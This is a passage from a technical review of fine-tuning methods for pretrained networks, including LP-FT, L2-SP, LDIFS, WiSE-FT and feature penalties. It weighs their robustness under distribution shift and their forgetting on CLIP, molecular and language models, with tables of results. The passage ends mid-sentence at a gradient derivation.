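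This is one dataset, and it suits methods that stay close to the pretrained network because its images come from ImageNet. The search for the weight penalty's settings covered 30 combinations of learning rate and penalty strength, compared with six learning rates for LP-FT, so the penalty did not lack tuning. But the search selected settings by target accuracy, on which the penalty and full fine-tuning tied. That gave little basis for choosing a stronger penalty, even if one would have helped on the shifted images.

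LP-FT can suffer from the same problem. With a CLIP vision transformer on Living-17, it trailed linear probing by 1.5 points on shifted data when the stopping point was chosen using target data. When the stopping point was chosen using shifted data, LP-FT scored 87.9% and linear probing 88.3%, a difference within the noise, while full fine-tuning reached 84.4%.

### Quality of the pretrained features

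In the linear theory, linear probing is guaranteed to beat full fine-tuning under shift only if the pretrained features are nearly perfect. Kumar and colleagues checked this on Living-17 by switching to a MoCo-v1 network, which was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. Full fine-tuning scored 96% on target data and 71% on shifted data, while linear probing scored 92% and 66%. With MoCo-v2, linear probing had led by more than four points under shift. Switching to the weaker features lowered its accuracy on shifted data by 16 points, but lowered full fine-tuning's by only seven, because full fine-tuning can repair features that linear probing leaves fixed.

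LP-FT can also lose accuracy on shifted data, because it starts from the probe's head. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with images corrupted in 15 ways, which made the networks robust to noise, blur and similar damage. They then adapted the networks to a harder dataset using only clean images, and tested them on clean images and on four kinds of corruption absent from pretraining. The table averages their results over three architectures.

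| Pretraining data, target data | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT | Learning without Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 17.3 | 53.0 | 50.5 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 7.7 | 21.2 | 19.6 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 21.1 | 21.5 | 24.0 | 24.6 |

On all three architectures, LP-FT did worse than full fine-tuning after pretraining on ten classes but better after pretraining on a hundred. This fits Ren and colleagues' earlier finding that probing features from CIFAR-10 was a bad start for classifying flowers. Learning without Forgetting, which Pogoncheff and Beyeler describe as limiting how much the final-layer features change, beat full fine-tuning in all nine combinations of network and data. A penalty may therefore still help when the features are too poor for LP-FT. However, these scores combine clean and corrupted images, so they don't measure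 accuracy on shifted data alone.

The evidence on feature penalties for CLIP comes from Morelli and colleagues, who compared a plain last-layer penalty with SAE-FT. On camera-trap photographs of animals, where zero-shot CLIP has an F1 score of only 11.0 on shifted data, full fine-tuning reached 35.6, the plain penalty 34.7, and WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 30.8. Zero-shot CLIP was also weak on satellite images, with 18.7% accuracy in the worst group, but the penalty reached 42.8%, compared with 40.2% for full fine-tuning. A poor zero-shot score therefore doesn't reliably predict that anchoring will fail. The text-based head may be poor while the features are good enough.

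A linear probe's target accuracy is a more direct check, but it can also mislead. The probe trailed full fine-tuning by four points with MoCo-v1 and by far more after pretraining on CIFAR-10, and freezing the backbone was a mistake in both cases. But on the FMoW satellite images, the probe trailed by 7.4 points on target data and was still 4.6 points more accurate under shift. The evidence that full fine-tuning beats linear probing when features are poor is fairly strong, since theory and experiments agree. It is much less clear how poor the features have to be before LP-FT or a penalty does harm.

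### Size of the shift

If the shifted data closely resemble the target data, the method that is most accurate on the target data should also be most accurate on the shifted data. On CIFAR-10.1, a close replica of CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning beat linear probing, 92.3% to 82.7%. LP-FT reached 93.5%, so it still helped when target and shifted accuracy did not conflict.

The ImageNet tests show the effect of shift size in one experiment. The next table combines two experiments on the same CLIP model, ViT-B/16. Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, and Morelli and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with their last-layer feature penalty.

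| Shifted test | Full fine-tuning (Kumar) | Linear probing (Kumar) | Full fine-tuning (Morelli) | Feature penalty (Morelli) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica of ImageNet | 71.5 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.9 |
| Sketches | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.1 | 53.1 |
| Artistic renditions | 52.4 | 70.6 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| Difficult photographs | 27.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 | 52.4 |

On the replica, linear probing was less accurate than full fine-tuning, while the feature penalty was about two points more accurate. Both had much larger gains over full fine-tuning on the other three tests. The penalty also raised target accuracy from 81.3% to 82.8%, so it improved robustness without worsening the fit.

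The gains in the two experiments are hard to compare because the full fine-tuning baselines differ so much. On artistic renditions, Morelli and colleagues, who took their table's figures from another paper, report a full fine-tuning score 19 points higher than Kumar and colleagues measured. Averaged over the four tests, LP-FT scored 60.6% in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, only 1.5 points above the 59.1% that Morelli and colleagues report for full fine-tuning. Some of LP-FT's large advantage on ImageNet may therefore reflect a weak baseline.

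Mukhoti and colleagues judged LDIFS by target accuracy and forgetting, so these results are the nearest evidence on how it would perform under shift. Morelli and colleagues note the similarity. But LDIFS matches features at five depths, which could preserve more of what the shifted images need or could restrict useful learning. A test of the last layer alone doesn't show which effect would be larger.

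A larger shift does not guarantee a gain for LP-FT either. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) repeated three of Kumar and colleagues' experiments with the same types of pretrained network:

| Training data | Shifted accuracy, full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (mean of STL and CIFAR-10.1) | 87.5 | 81.9 | 86.8 |
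| DomainNet sketches | 45.2 | 80.1 | 79.9 |
| Living-17 | 71.7 | 81.2 | 82.6 |

LP-FT's advantage reappeared on DomainNet and Living-17 but not on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning did about as well as in the original experiment, while LP-FT scored 5.3 points lower than before. Trivedi and colleagues also report that LP-FT needed very small learning rates and frozen batch-normalisation settings to do acceptably on DomainNet and Living-17. LP-FT has the best record of the three methods under large shifts, but only when the fine-tuning stage is gentle.

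### Kind of model and pretraining

Preserving pretrained features helps CLIP models a lot because fine-tuning can greatly reduce their accuracy on shifted data. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, from eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs. They fine-tuned a model on one variant and measured how much this changed its average accuracy on the other seven. They repeated this for each variant and averaged the results. The table gives the average change in percentage points for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, by pretraining data.

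| Method | ImageNet-1K, labelled | ImageNet-21K, labelled | OpenAI's CLIP data | LAION-2B captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 | −37.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.7 | −12.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | +3.1 | −1.0 | −33.1 | −33.9 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |

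The benchmark does not include L2-SP or LDIFS. The most similar method to L2-SP that it tests is elastic weight consolidation, which adds a Fisher-weighted penalty on weight changes. Elastic weight consolidation saved about 25 points with both CLIP models, while LP-FT saved about one. LP-FT had little to improve because every model had already trained on ImageNet-1K and kept the resulting classifier, so full fine-tuning also started with a trained head.

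Much of the 38-point losses came from the training settings. Hwang and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001 for most methods. When they switched to AdamW with a rate of 0.00001, the loss for the LAION-2B model under full fine-tuning fell from 38.1 points to 4.8. The two CLIP models were still the least robust of the ViT-B/16 models after fine-tuning, so the type of pretraining seems to matter. But the benchmark mainly shows which methods limit the damage from harsh training settings, and a smaller learning rate may prevent much of the same damage.

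In this benchmark, freezing the backbone can do worse than full fine-tuning. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1K, linear probing lost 11.2 points, full fine-tuning lost 5.2 and LP-FT lost 5.1, while WiSE-FT gained 1.2.

Results from the same benchmark are evidence against the idea that a good starting head protects the features. Hwang and colleagues also tested CLIP models that had not been trained on ImageNet, using the zero-shot head. Full fine-tuning lowered the average accuracy of a ViT-B/16 model by 31.2 points if it was pretrained by OpenAI and by 37.4 points if it was pretrained on LAION-2B. The LAION-2B model fell from 53.5% to 16.1%, although its head worked well before fine-tuning. Elastic weight consolidation limited the losses to 8.8 and 13.1 points.

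This is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee that a good head is safe only if the features are perfect. When a zero-shot head is wrong on many training images, the large errors cause changes in the backbone. The result is still evidence against relying on the head alone, and for a penalty that stays active throughout training. The main weakness of this evidence is again the harsh training, since milder settings might have preserved much more.

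Models pretrained on more data lost more accuracy on shifted data. Among the smaller ViT-B/32 models with zero-shot heads, full fine-tuning lowered it by 7.3 points for the model pretrained on LAION-100M, 23.8 for LAION-400M and 33.0 for LAION-2B. Hwang and colleagues could not identify the mechanism. They ruled out simple overfitting because the OpenAI model learned the new data more slowly than the others, yet it and the LAION-2B model lost the most robustness.

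L2-SP's clear gains under shift came with ResNet-50s on Living-17 and DomainNet. Tian et al. and Asadollahzadeh et al. found almost no gain with CLIP transformers on ImageNet. These experiments also differ in data and training settings, so the architecture may not explain the difference. Still, the evidence that L2-SP protects a CLIP transformer's accuracy under shift is weak.

The ranking changes again outside vision. *RoFt-Mol* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared eight fine-tuning methods on networks that predict molecular properties. Some networks had learned from unlabelled molecules (self-supervised pretraining) and others from labelled properties (supervised pretraining). The shifted tests used molecules with either different core structures, called scaffolds, or different sizes. The table shows the AUC for one network of each type, averaged over eight classification datasets.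 AUC is the percentage chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50.

| Pretraining and shift | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT | L2-SP | Feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, new scaffolds | 73.78 | 71.49 | 72.65 | 73.07 | 71.62 |
| Self-supervised, new sizes | 71.79 | 69.02 | 71.83 | 71.18 | 69.38 |
| Supervised, new scaffolds | 73.95 | 73.02 | 73.92 | 69.95 | 75.47 |
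| Supervised, new sizes | 72.53 | 69.18 | 72.01 | 67.00 | 70.72 |

Linear probing performed worse than full fine-tuning in every row. For the self-supervised network, Liu and colleagues attribute this to features that are too general for the specific molecular tasks. LP-FT gave no clear gain in any row, and L2-SP seriously harmed the supervised network's performance.

The feature penalty, which matches only the final representation, improved the supervised network by 1.5 points on new scaffolds. Nearly three quarters of that gain came from the toxicity dataset ClinTox, and the network's pretraining had included a closely related toxicity task. This suggests that a feature penalty works best when the network was pretrained on something close to the target task. From their rankings over six pretrained models, Liu and colleagues conclude more broadly that feature penalties suit supervised pretraining,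 while methods that combine old and new weights suit self-supervised pretraining. Their conclusion about self-supervised pretraining depends mostly on results with very few labels.

On the supervised network, updating only selected layers and the head did better than any method in the table, with 76.25 on new scaffolds and 74.36 on new sizes. So it may be worth trying a few different sets of trainable layers before adding a penalty.

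### Amount of training data

Linear probing's advantage under shift holds for large training sets as well as small ones. The training sets in Kumar and colleagues' experiments ranged from about 20,000 images to more than a million, and linear probing was more accurate on most shifted tests at both extremes. The gap was widest on DomainNet, one of the smallest sets.

Small training sets make full fine-tuning riskier for CLIP. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on fewer ImageNet images per class, accuracy fell on both ImageNet and its shifted versions. Changing the learning rate or the number of epochs did not remove the effect. In another test, they took models already trained on ImageNet's training set and fine-tuned them on its much smaller validation set. A LAION-2B model lost 16.2 points on the replica of ImageNet and 32.5 on artistic renditions, while a model pretrained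 only on labelled ImageNet images gained 0.4 and 2.9 points. The validation images are ordinary photographs, so the unusual style of ImageNet-RIB's cartoons and sketches can't explain the losses.

With 50 or 100 labelled molecules, Liu and colleagues found that LP-FT was among the worst methods for self-supervised networks, especially for predicting a number rather than a class. They think that it underfits and becomes biased towards the few examples. WiSE-FT did best on classification. On numerical prediction, L2-SP did especially well among the specialised methods, although full fine-tuning was also strong. In predicting how well molecules of a different size from the training ones dissolve in water, L2-SP's typical error with 100 examples was 1.73, against 2.22 for WiSE-FT.

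When labels are scarce, the evidence favours anchoring the weights to their pretrained values over training the head first. The evidence is moderately strong for molecules. For images, it comes mainly from elastic weight consolidation on CLIP under harsh training, and that method differs from L2-SP in how strongly it penalises changes to each weight.

### Failures that feature distortion does not explain

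Trivedi and colleagues argue that reducing feature distortion is not enough to make a model reliable. On CIFAR-10, LP-FT kept features closer to the pretrained ones than full fine-tuning did (similarity scores of 0.79 and 0.68), but full fine-tuning was more accurate on images with common corruptions such as noise and blur (74.3% against 69.2%). LP-FT was more accurate on corrupted images from Living-17 and DomainNet.

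They propose another cause, simplicity bias, which is the tendency of networks to rely on the easiest cue that works. To test this, they joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit. The photograph determined the label, but each class nearly always came with the same digit, such as a 2 for birds. They then tested the networks on STL photographs with random digits, so a network that relied on the digit would score about 10%.

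| Share of training images with the usual digit | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.1 | 60.2 | 84.2 | 18.2 |
| 99% | 78.6 | 36.3 | 78.1 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 77.0 | 27.0 | 75.5 | 10.6 |

Full fine-tuning relied heavily on the digits. It scored at least 97.9% on STL photographs that kept the usual pairing, so a shifted test that preserved this easy cue would not have revealed the reliance. LP-FT relied on the digits slightly more than linear probing when the pairing was perfect or nearly perfect, and less when 5% of the images broke it. The objection therefore limits what we can expect LP-FT to fix, but it gives no reason to prefer full fine-tuning.

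Trivedi and colleagues explain how the first stage can leave the model relying on a simple cue. If the probe already fits the training images by using the digits, little error remains for the second stage to reduce, so the model learns little from the photographs. To prevent this, they make the probe's task harder. In one version, they train the probe to give the same prediction when its input features are perturbed in the direction that disrupts that prediction most.

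This raised LP-FT's shifted accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.8% to 89.0% and its accuracy on corrupted images from 69.2% to 74.4%, while the features stayed as similar to the pretrained ones as before. Two models whose features have changed by the same amount can therefore differ noticeably in accuracy on shifted data, which is good evidence that distortion is only part of the explanation. The remedy made almost no difference on Living-17 or DomainNet, where ordinary LP-FT already worked well.

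Preserving part of a network's internal structure may not preserve its robustness either. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) trained small transformers from random weights to classify 100 ImageNet classes while copying a pretrained network's attention maps, which record how much each part of an image draws on every other part inside a transformer. The trained networks' maps ended up 97 times closer to the original than those of a network fine-tuned from the pretrained weights. When training stopped early, however, the networks that copied the maps kept a smaller share of their accuracy under shift than the fine-tuned network did.

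Ponnock predicted that the copied networks would become more robust if different parts of the image attended to different places. He added a penalty that encouraged this and increased it until the attention pattern had moved by half the distance between the copied and fine-tuned networks. At equal target accuracy, robustness did not detectably change. He concludes by elimination that the deficit probably lies in the features, but he did not test this by changing the features directly. The experiment covers one small architecture and one pretrained network.

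Training time mattered more. The copied networks' robustness kept rising after target accuracy had levelled off and met the stopping rule. Three of them were trained for their full schedules, and for two of these the gap to fine-tuning fell below the threshold Ponnock had set in advance. Most of the comparisons between LP-FT and the penalties also used target accuracy to choose when to stop. That rule could distort the ranking if some methods gain robustness later than others, although networks that start from pretrained weights may behave differently.

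Hwang and colleagues found a similar mismatch between internal change and robustness. When they fine-tuned CLIP models, one layer in the sixth block changed especially sharply, but freezing it increased the LAION-2B model's average loss from 38.1 points to 50.1. A large change in one part of a network is therefore a weak reason to anchor that part. The case for penalising feature change is stronger because Morelli and colleagues tested the penalty itself, and accuracy on shifted data rose. However, they tested it only on the last layer of one CLIP architecture.

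## How much target accuracy each method gives up to limit forgetting

Mukhoti and colleagues ran the fullest comparison of the three methods on forgetting, using CLIP. Only LDIFS avoided forgetting on average while staying close to full fine-tuning's accuracy on the target tasks. L2-SP also avoided forgetting on average but gave up more than a percentage point of target accuracy. LP-FT kept most of the target accuracy but still forgot.

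### The CLIP benchmark

Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned the image network of CLIP ViT-B/32 once with each of eight methods on each of ten tasks: car models, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, textures, satellite images, traffic signs, handwritten digits, aerial scenes, house numbers and ImageNet. They then measured probe change on the other datasets, eight for most tasks. They used ImageNet only for training, and left out the two CIFAR datasets when testing models trained on it. Target accuracy is the accuracy of a linear probe on the fine-tuned network.

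Weighting the ten tasks equally, the paper's per-task results work out to these means:

| Method | Starting head | Target accuracy | Probe change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Zero-shot | 91.90 | −4.37 |
| LP-FT | Probed | 91.55 | −2.59 |
| L2-SP | Probed | 90.69 | +0.29 |
| LDIFS | Probed | 91.66 | +0.86 |

LDIFS lost 0.2 points of target accuracy relative to full fine-tuning, and L2-SP lost 1.2. LDIFS beat L2-SP on target accuracy in nine of the ten tasks and on probe change in eight. With only one run per task and method, differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

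LP-FT's small loss of target accuracy comes from textures, where it scored 72.2% against 77.2% for full fine-tuning. On the other nine tasks, it was slightly ahead on average. Linear probing alone had already reached 72.1% on textures, so the fine-tuning stage added almost nothing. One likely reason is that the dataset has only 1,880 training images, and a linear probe can fit most of them, leaving little error for fine-tuning to reduce.

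The benchmark also included L2-SP and LDIFS with a zero-shot starting head, FLYP, and a version of FLYP that trains both of CLIP's networks with cross-entropy. The next table covers all eight methods and linear probing, again with equal weights, but leaves out ImageNet:

| Method | Target accuracy, nine tasks | Probe change |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 85.1 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.0 | −4.7 |
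| FLYP | 93.3 | −5.5 |
| FLYP with cross-entropy | 92.8 | −4.1 |
| LP-FT | 92.6 | −2.8 |
| L2-SP, zero-shot head | 91.9 | −1.6 |
| L2-SP, probed head | 91.8 | +0.3 |
| LDIFS, zero-shot head | 93.1 | +0.6 |
| LDIFS, probed head | 92.7 | +0.9 |

Freezing the backbone prevents forgetting but lowers target accuracy by 7.9 points. Adding small trainable modules also sacrifices accuracy when the pretrained features are poor. On images of house numbers, the best of three such methods reached 69.8%, compared with 97.3% for full fine-tuning.

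The starting head matters much more for L2-SP than for LDIFS. Starting from a linear-probed head instead of the zero-shot head improved the probe change by 1.9 points for L2-SP and 0.3 for LDIFS. L2-SP's good result on forgetting therefore applies to L2-SP combined with the first stage of LP-FT. Li and colleagues originally started L2-SP from a random head. LDIFS did well with either head, and its target accuracy was slightly higher with the zero-shot head.

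### Why traffic signs and house numbers differ

The averages hide large differences between tasks, as two of them show:

| Fine-tuning task | Measure | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT | L2-SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Target accuracy | 98.52 | 98.53 | 95.00 | 97.81 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Probe change | −5.90 | −0.94 | +1.18 | +1.27 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Target accuracy | 97.30 | 97.50 | 96.54 | 96.95 |
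| House numbers (SVHN) | Probe change | −11.12 | −8.73 | −2.11 | −0.29 |

After LP-FT on traffic signs, probe accuracy rose by 18.1 points on house numbers and fell on all seven other datasets, by 3.7 points on average. The gain on house numbers offsets most of these losses in the overall average, which makes LP-FT seem to forget little. Many traffic signs show speed limits, so learning to read them probably helps with house numbers. LP-FT on house numbers raised accuracy on signs by 5.0 points, but there was less room to improve because the pretrained probe already scored 86.7% on signs, compared with 65.5% on house numbers. It also lowered accuracy by 15.3 points on car models, 18.1 on CIFAR-100 and 15.1 on textures.

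Learning house numbers also requires more change to the network. LP-FT raised target accuracy by 32 points there and by only 12 on traffic signs, so the probe left larger errors, which then altered the backbone during fine-tuning. This can't fully explain the losses, because LP-FT still had an average probe change of −6.0 on handwritten digits, where the pretrained probe was already 98.7% accurate. The length of training doesn't explain them either, because LP-FT lost only 0.9 points on ImageNet, which required about 100,000 steps, far more than any other task.

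A more plausible cause is the narrow range of training images. A network can classify digits while ignoring most colours, textures and object parts, so nothing in the task itself preserves the features that represent them. Classifying ImageNet's thousand classes uses many more features. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not vary the range of images independently of other factors.

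House numbers also affect the comparison between the two penalties, because probe accuracy on them has so much room to improve. After training on handwritten digits, it rose by 16.8 points with LDIFS and 7.5 with L2-SP, while both methods gained an average of 0.6 points on the remaining seven datasets. Across the eight fine-tuning tasks other than house numbers and ImageNet, the average change in probe accuracy is about 0.5 points better with LDIFS than with L2-SP. Leaving house numbers out of the evaluation cuts that difference to about 0.2. Much of LDIFS's advantage in these tasks therefore comes from better transfer to one dataset rather than better preservation of CLIP's pretrained features.

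LDIFS's advantage is much larger for someone who keeps CLIP's zero-shot head. After training on house numbers, average accuracy on the eight other datasets fell by 25.4 points with LP-FT, 11.8 with L2-SP and 2.7 with LDIFS. The LDIFS average includes a 19.6-point gain on handwritten digits and a 13.7-point loss on satellite images, so a user who relies on the zero-shot head would still need to check each important task separately. With a retrained probe, the loss on satellite images was only 0.8 points.

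### Other architectures and sequences of tasks

The benchmark used a single CLIP network. Huang and colleagues tested other CLIP architectures, FLAVA (another image-and-text model), and DINOv2 and MAE, which learn from images without captions. Their method, Proxy-FDA, had the highest probe change on every network, and the change was always positive.

Forgetting can accumulate when a network learns several tasks in a row. Mukhoti and colleagues tested three sequences, each starting with house numbers and ending with aerial scenes, with a different task in the middle. For these sequences they compare the final model with the best earlier model on each dataset, so forgetting includes the loss of anything the network learned along the way. The table shows how much accuracy on house numbers changed by the end of the sequence, using the figures that Huang and colleagues list:

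| Middle task | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT | L2-SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −7.13 | −6.46 | −4.53 | −0.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | −7.28 | −2.73 | −6.12 | −0.65 |
| Car models | −1.45 | −0.76 | −0.44 | −0.17 |

L2-SP protected the first task less well than it protected CLIP's original abilities. When CIFAR-100 was the middle task, L2-SP lost more than twice as much accuracy on house numbers as LP-FT did. One would expect this if the anchor remained the original CLIP weights throughout, because the penalty would then pull the network away from what it had just learned. Resetting the anchor after each task might reduce this loss, but it would also weaken the protection of CLIP's original abilities.

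On six datasets outside the sequences, L2-SP lost 0.0 to 1.7 points and LP-FT lost 4.0 to 4.5, while LDIFS ranged from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 0.2. LDIFS also reached 95.0% to 95.3% accuracy on the final task, about the same as full fine-tuning, while L2-SP reached at most 93.4%.

Researchers in continual learning, which studies networks that learn tasks one after another, often treat joint training as an upper bound. Joint training keeps the data from earlier tasks and retrains on everything at each step. In the three sequences, it kept slightly more accuracy on house numbers than LDIFS, for example 97.0% against 96.7% when CIFAR-10 was the middle task. But it lost 4.7 to 5.0 points on the datasets outside the sequence. Replaying old training data protects the tasks in that data but does little for CLIP's other abilities, for which no training data are available.

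Mukhoti and colleagues also report that LDIFS forgot less than five classic continual-learning methods did. They then tested it on Split ImageNet-R, which divides artistic renditions of ImageNet's objects into groups of classes that the network learns in turn. LDIFS averaged 83.6% accuracy, and SLCA, the best of five specialised methods, averaged 81.2%, each with an uncertainty of about 1.2 points. Split ImageNet-R measures only how well a network retains the classes in the sequence, not how well it retains the rest of CLIP's knowledge.

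### Adding weight interpolation

Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones, as in WiSE-FT, reduced forgetting for every method in the benchmark. Mukhoti and colleagues chose the mixing weight by target validation accuracy and measured probe change on five other datasets:

| Method | CIFAR-10, before and after averaging | Satellite images, before and after | House numbers, before and after |
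|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −1.67, −0.10 | −5.62, −1.23 | −10.98, −7.20 |
| LP-FT | −1.49, −0.01 | −4.08, −0.76 | −9.20, −4.11 |
| L2-SP, probed head | +1.49, +1.96 | −0.87, +0.08 | −2.13, −0.23 |
| LDIFS, probed head | +1.72, +2.01 | +1.24, +1.96 | −0.18, +0.33 |

For plain fine-tuning, averaging removed most of the forgetting after CIFAR-10 and satellite images but only about a third after house numbers. It can be added to a penalty with little extra compute, but it can't reliably replace one when the task requires large changes to the network. With averaging added to both, L2-SP came within 0.6 points of LDIFS on house numbers and almost matched it on CIFAR-10.

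### Choosing the penalty strength

For each task, Mukhoti and colleagues tried seven values of λ for LDIFS (0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 10 and 100) and compared accuracy on held-out images from that task. λ = 10 generally did best, so they used it for all the reported results. They do not report a similar search for L2-SP.

L2-SP may therefore have been tested at a poor setting. Its largest loss of target accuracy was 3.5 points, on traffic signs, and the penalty may have been too strong for that task.

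Target validation data has a more basic weakness, which is that it cannot detect forgetting at all. Its images come from the same distribution as the training images, and its labels cover only the target classes. The results on handwritten digits show how little target accuracy can reveal:

| Method | Target accuracy | Probe change |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 99.67 | −8.76 |
| LP-FT | 99.68 | −6.02 |
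| L2-SP | 99.18 | +1.49 |
| LDIFS | 99.52 | +2.64 |

The four target accuracies lie within half a point of each other, while probe change varies by more than 11 points. Choosing by target accuracy would favour LP-FT over LDIFS for a gain of 0.16 points. Choosing λ for a single method this way would likewise favour a weaker penalty if it gave even slightly higher target accuracy, however much more the network forgot. LDIFS largely avoided this problem because a fairly strong penalty also did well on the target tasks, but that may not hold for a new task or network.

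A better procedure would add a validation set of other tasks. One could fine-tune at several values of λ, discard any that reduce target accuracy by more than the application allows, and keep the remaining value with the least forgetting on the other tasks. The final test then needs separate datasets, or the chosen λ will look better than it is. This requires one fine-tuning run per value, plus a new probe for each dataset unless the head is fixed.

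The choice of evaluation datasets matters because forgetting can be very uneven. *Efficient Few-Shot Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an example with LLaVA, which passes the output of CLIP's image network to a language model. Fully fine-tuning the image network on traffic signs while the language model stayed frozen reduced accuracy on satellite images from 76.1% to 25.6%, but accuracy on eight other datasets fell by an average of only 1.0 point. A validation set without satellite images would have shown almost none of this damage.

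### What a single setting leaves open

Each value of λ gives a method one target accuracy and one probe change. Plotting these pairs for many values of λ produces a trade-off curve. One method is clearly better than another if it forgets less at every level of target accuracy. The CLIP benchmark provides one point on the curve for each version of each penalty.

On average, the LDIFS point beats the L2-SP point on both measures. This doesn't settle which method has the better trade-off, because a weaker L2-SP penalty doesn't always mean more forgetting, so changing the penalty might improve both of L2-SP's results. When λ is very large, the backbone hardly moves, and L2-SP with a probed head becomes linear probing, with 85.1% target accuracy and no probe change on the nine tasks. When λ is zero, it becomes LP-FT, with 92.6% and −2.8. The tested setting lies between them, with 91.8% and +0.3,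 so as λ decreases, probe change must rise above zero before it falls.

If L2-SP's tested penalty was stronger than the one at the peak, weakening it would improve both target accuracy and probe change, and L2-SP might catch up with LDIFS. If it was already weaker, LDIFS's lead on both measures reflects a better curve, at least in that region. Running five or six strengths of each penalty on the same tasks would probably show which is true. Some tasks have no clear winner even at the tested settings. On CIFAR-100, L2-SP had the higher probe change (+1.03 against LDIFS's +0.86), but its target accuracy was two points lower.

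Some papers already report results at several settings. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) plots accuracy on the source and target tasks for penalty strengths from 10 to a million. Wortsman and colleagues list results for a range of mixing weights. For a fully fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the default weight of 0.5 gave a target accuracy 0.9 points below the best, and an average accuracy under distribution shift 0.5 points below the best.

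### Newer comparisons

Huang and colleagues published results in 2025 for the same ten tasks, and their figures for full fine-tuning, LP-FT, L2-SP and LDIFS match the earlier ones to the second decimal place. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce such a match, so the 2025 results are not an independent replication. The ranking of LDIFS above L2-SP on this benchmark still depends on one set of runs.

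FDA and Proxy-FDA preserve which images lie near each other instead of each image's exact features. For every image in a batch, FDA finds its nearest neighbours in the pretrained feature space, then trains the new features to keep those neighbours close and other images further away. Proxy-FDA also generates artificial features to make small datasets more varied. Over the ten tasks, FDA averaged 91.86% target accuracy and a probe change of +1.39, and Proxy-FDA averaged 91.82% and +1.54. FDA increased training time by 7% and Proxy-FDA by 17%.

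On satellite images, both methods moved individual features further than LDIFS did and still forgot less, which supports the view that LDIFS restricts some harmless changes. But Huang and colleagues tuned λ separately for each dataset, while LDIFS used the same value for all of them, so part of the 0.5 to 0.7 point improvement in probe change may come from the extra tuning.

Limiting forgetting can lower target accuracy much more than it did with LDIFS. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) describes FLOW, which gives easy training examples more weight and has no feature penalty. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 91.8% on the target tasks and lost 42.1 points on ImageNet. FLOW lost only 2.9 points on ImageNet but averaged 86.3% on the targets, 5.5 points below ordinary fine-tuning. LDIFS gave up 0.2 points of target accuracy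 in the CLIP benchmark. The experiments differ in the network, the tasks and the measure of forgetting, so these results do not rank the two methods, but LDIFS's small loss of target accuracy may not carry over to other networks.

Results for weight penalties disagree more sharply. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) includes an L2 penalty that limits how far a language model moves from its pretrained state. After fine-tuning with this penalty on one of the target tasks, a Qwen model lost an average of 5.4 points on four general benchmarks, and a Llama model lost 6.4. In the FLOW experiments on language models, the L2 penalty stood out for target performance and WiSE-FT for preserving general ability. In the CLIP benchmark, L2-SP had the lowest target accuracy of the eight methods but was among the best at limiting forgetting.

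Differences between image and language models may explain some of this, but the choice of λ may too. For the Qwen and Llama results, the researchers tuned each method's settings and kept the checkpoint with the best target validation score, which tends to favor weak penalties. Training with a weak L2 penalty is much like ordinary fine-tuning, with good target performance but considerable forgetting. Results at several penalty strengths would show whether these models need a different kind of regularization or only a stronger L2 penalty.

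## What carries over to language models

A generative language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output layer works like a classifier's head, with one weight vector for each token in the vocabulary. Fine-tuning on medical questions or computer code uses the same vocabulary, so the output layer starts from its pretrained weights. The closest case in vision is CLIP with its zero-shot head. The purpose of LP-FT's first stage is to replace a random head with a trained one, which a language model already has.

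A classifier built on a language model usually gets a new head, such as one with two outputs for sorting reviews into positive and negative, so the random-head problem returns and LP-FT applies directly. Tomihari and Sato used classifiers of this kind in the RoBERTa experiments for their neural tangent kernel analysis.

A good output layer does not prevent forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions with answers written by a larger model. Accuracy on the target task rose by 11.1 points, but average accuracy on other tasks, such as arithmetic and following instructions, fell by 38.5 points.

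### Forgetting in the output layer

Some of this loss can occur in the output layer itself. If h is the feature vector at one position and pₜ the probability that the model gives token t, the gradient for that token's weight vector is

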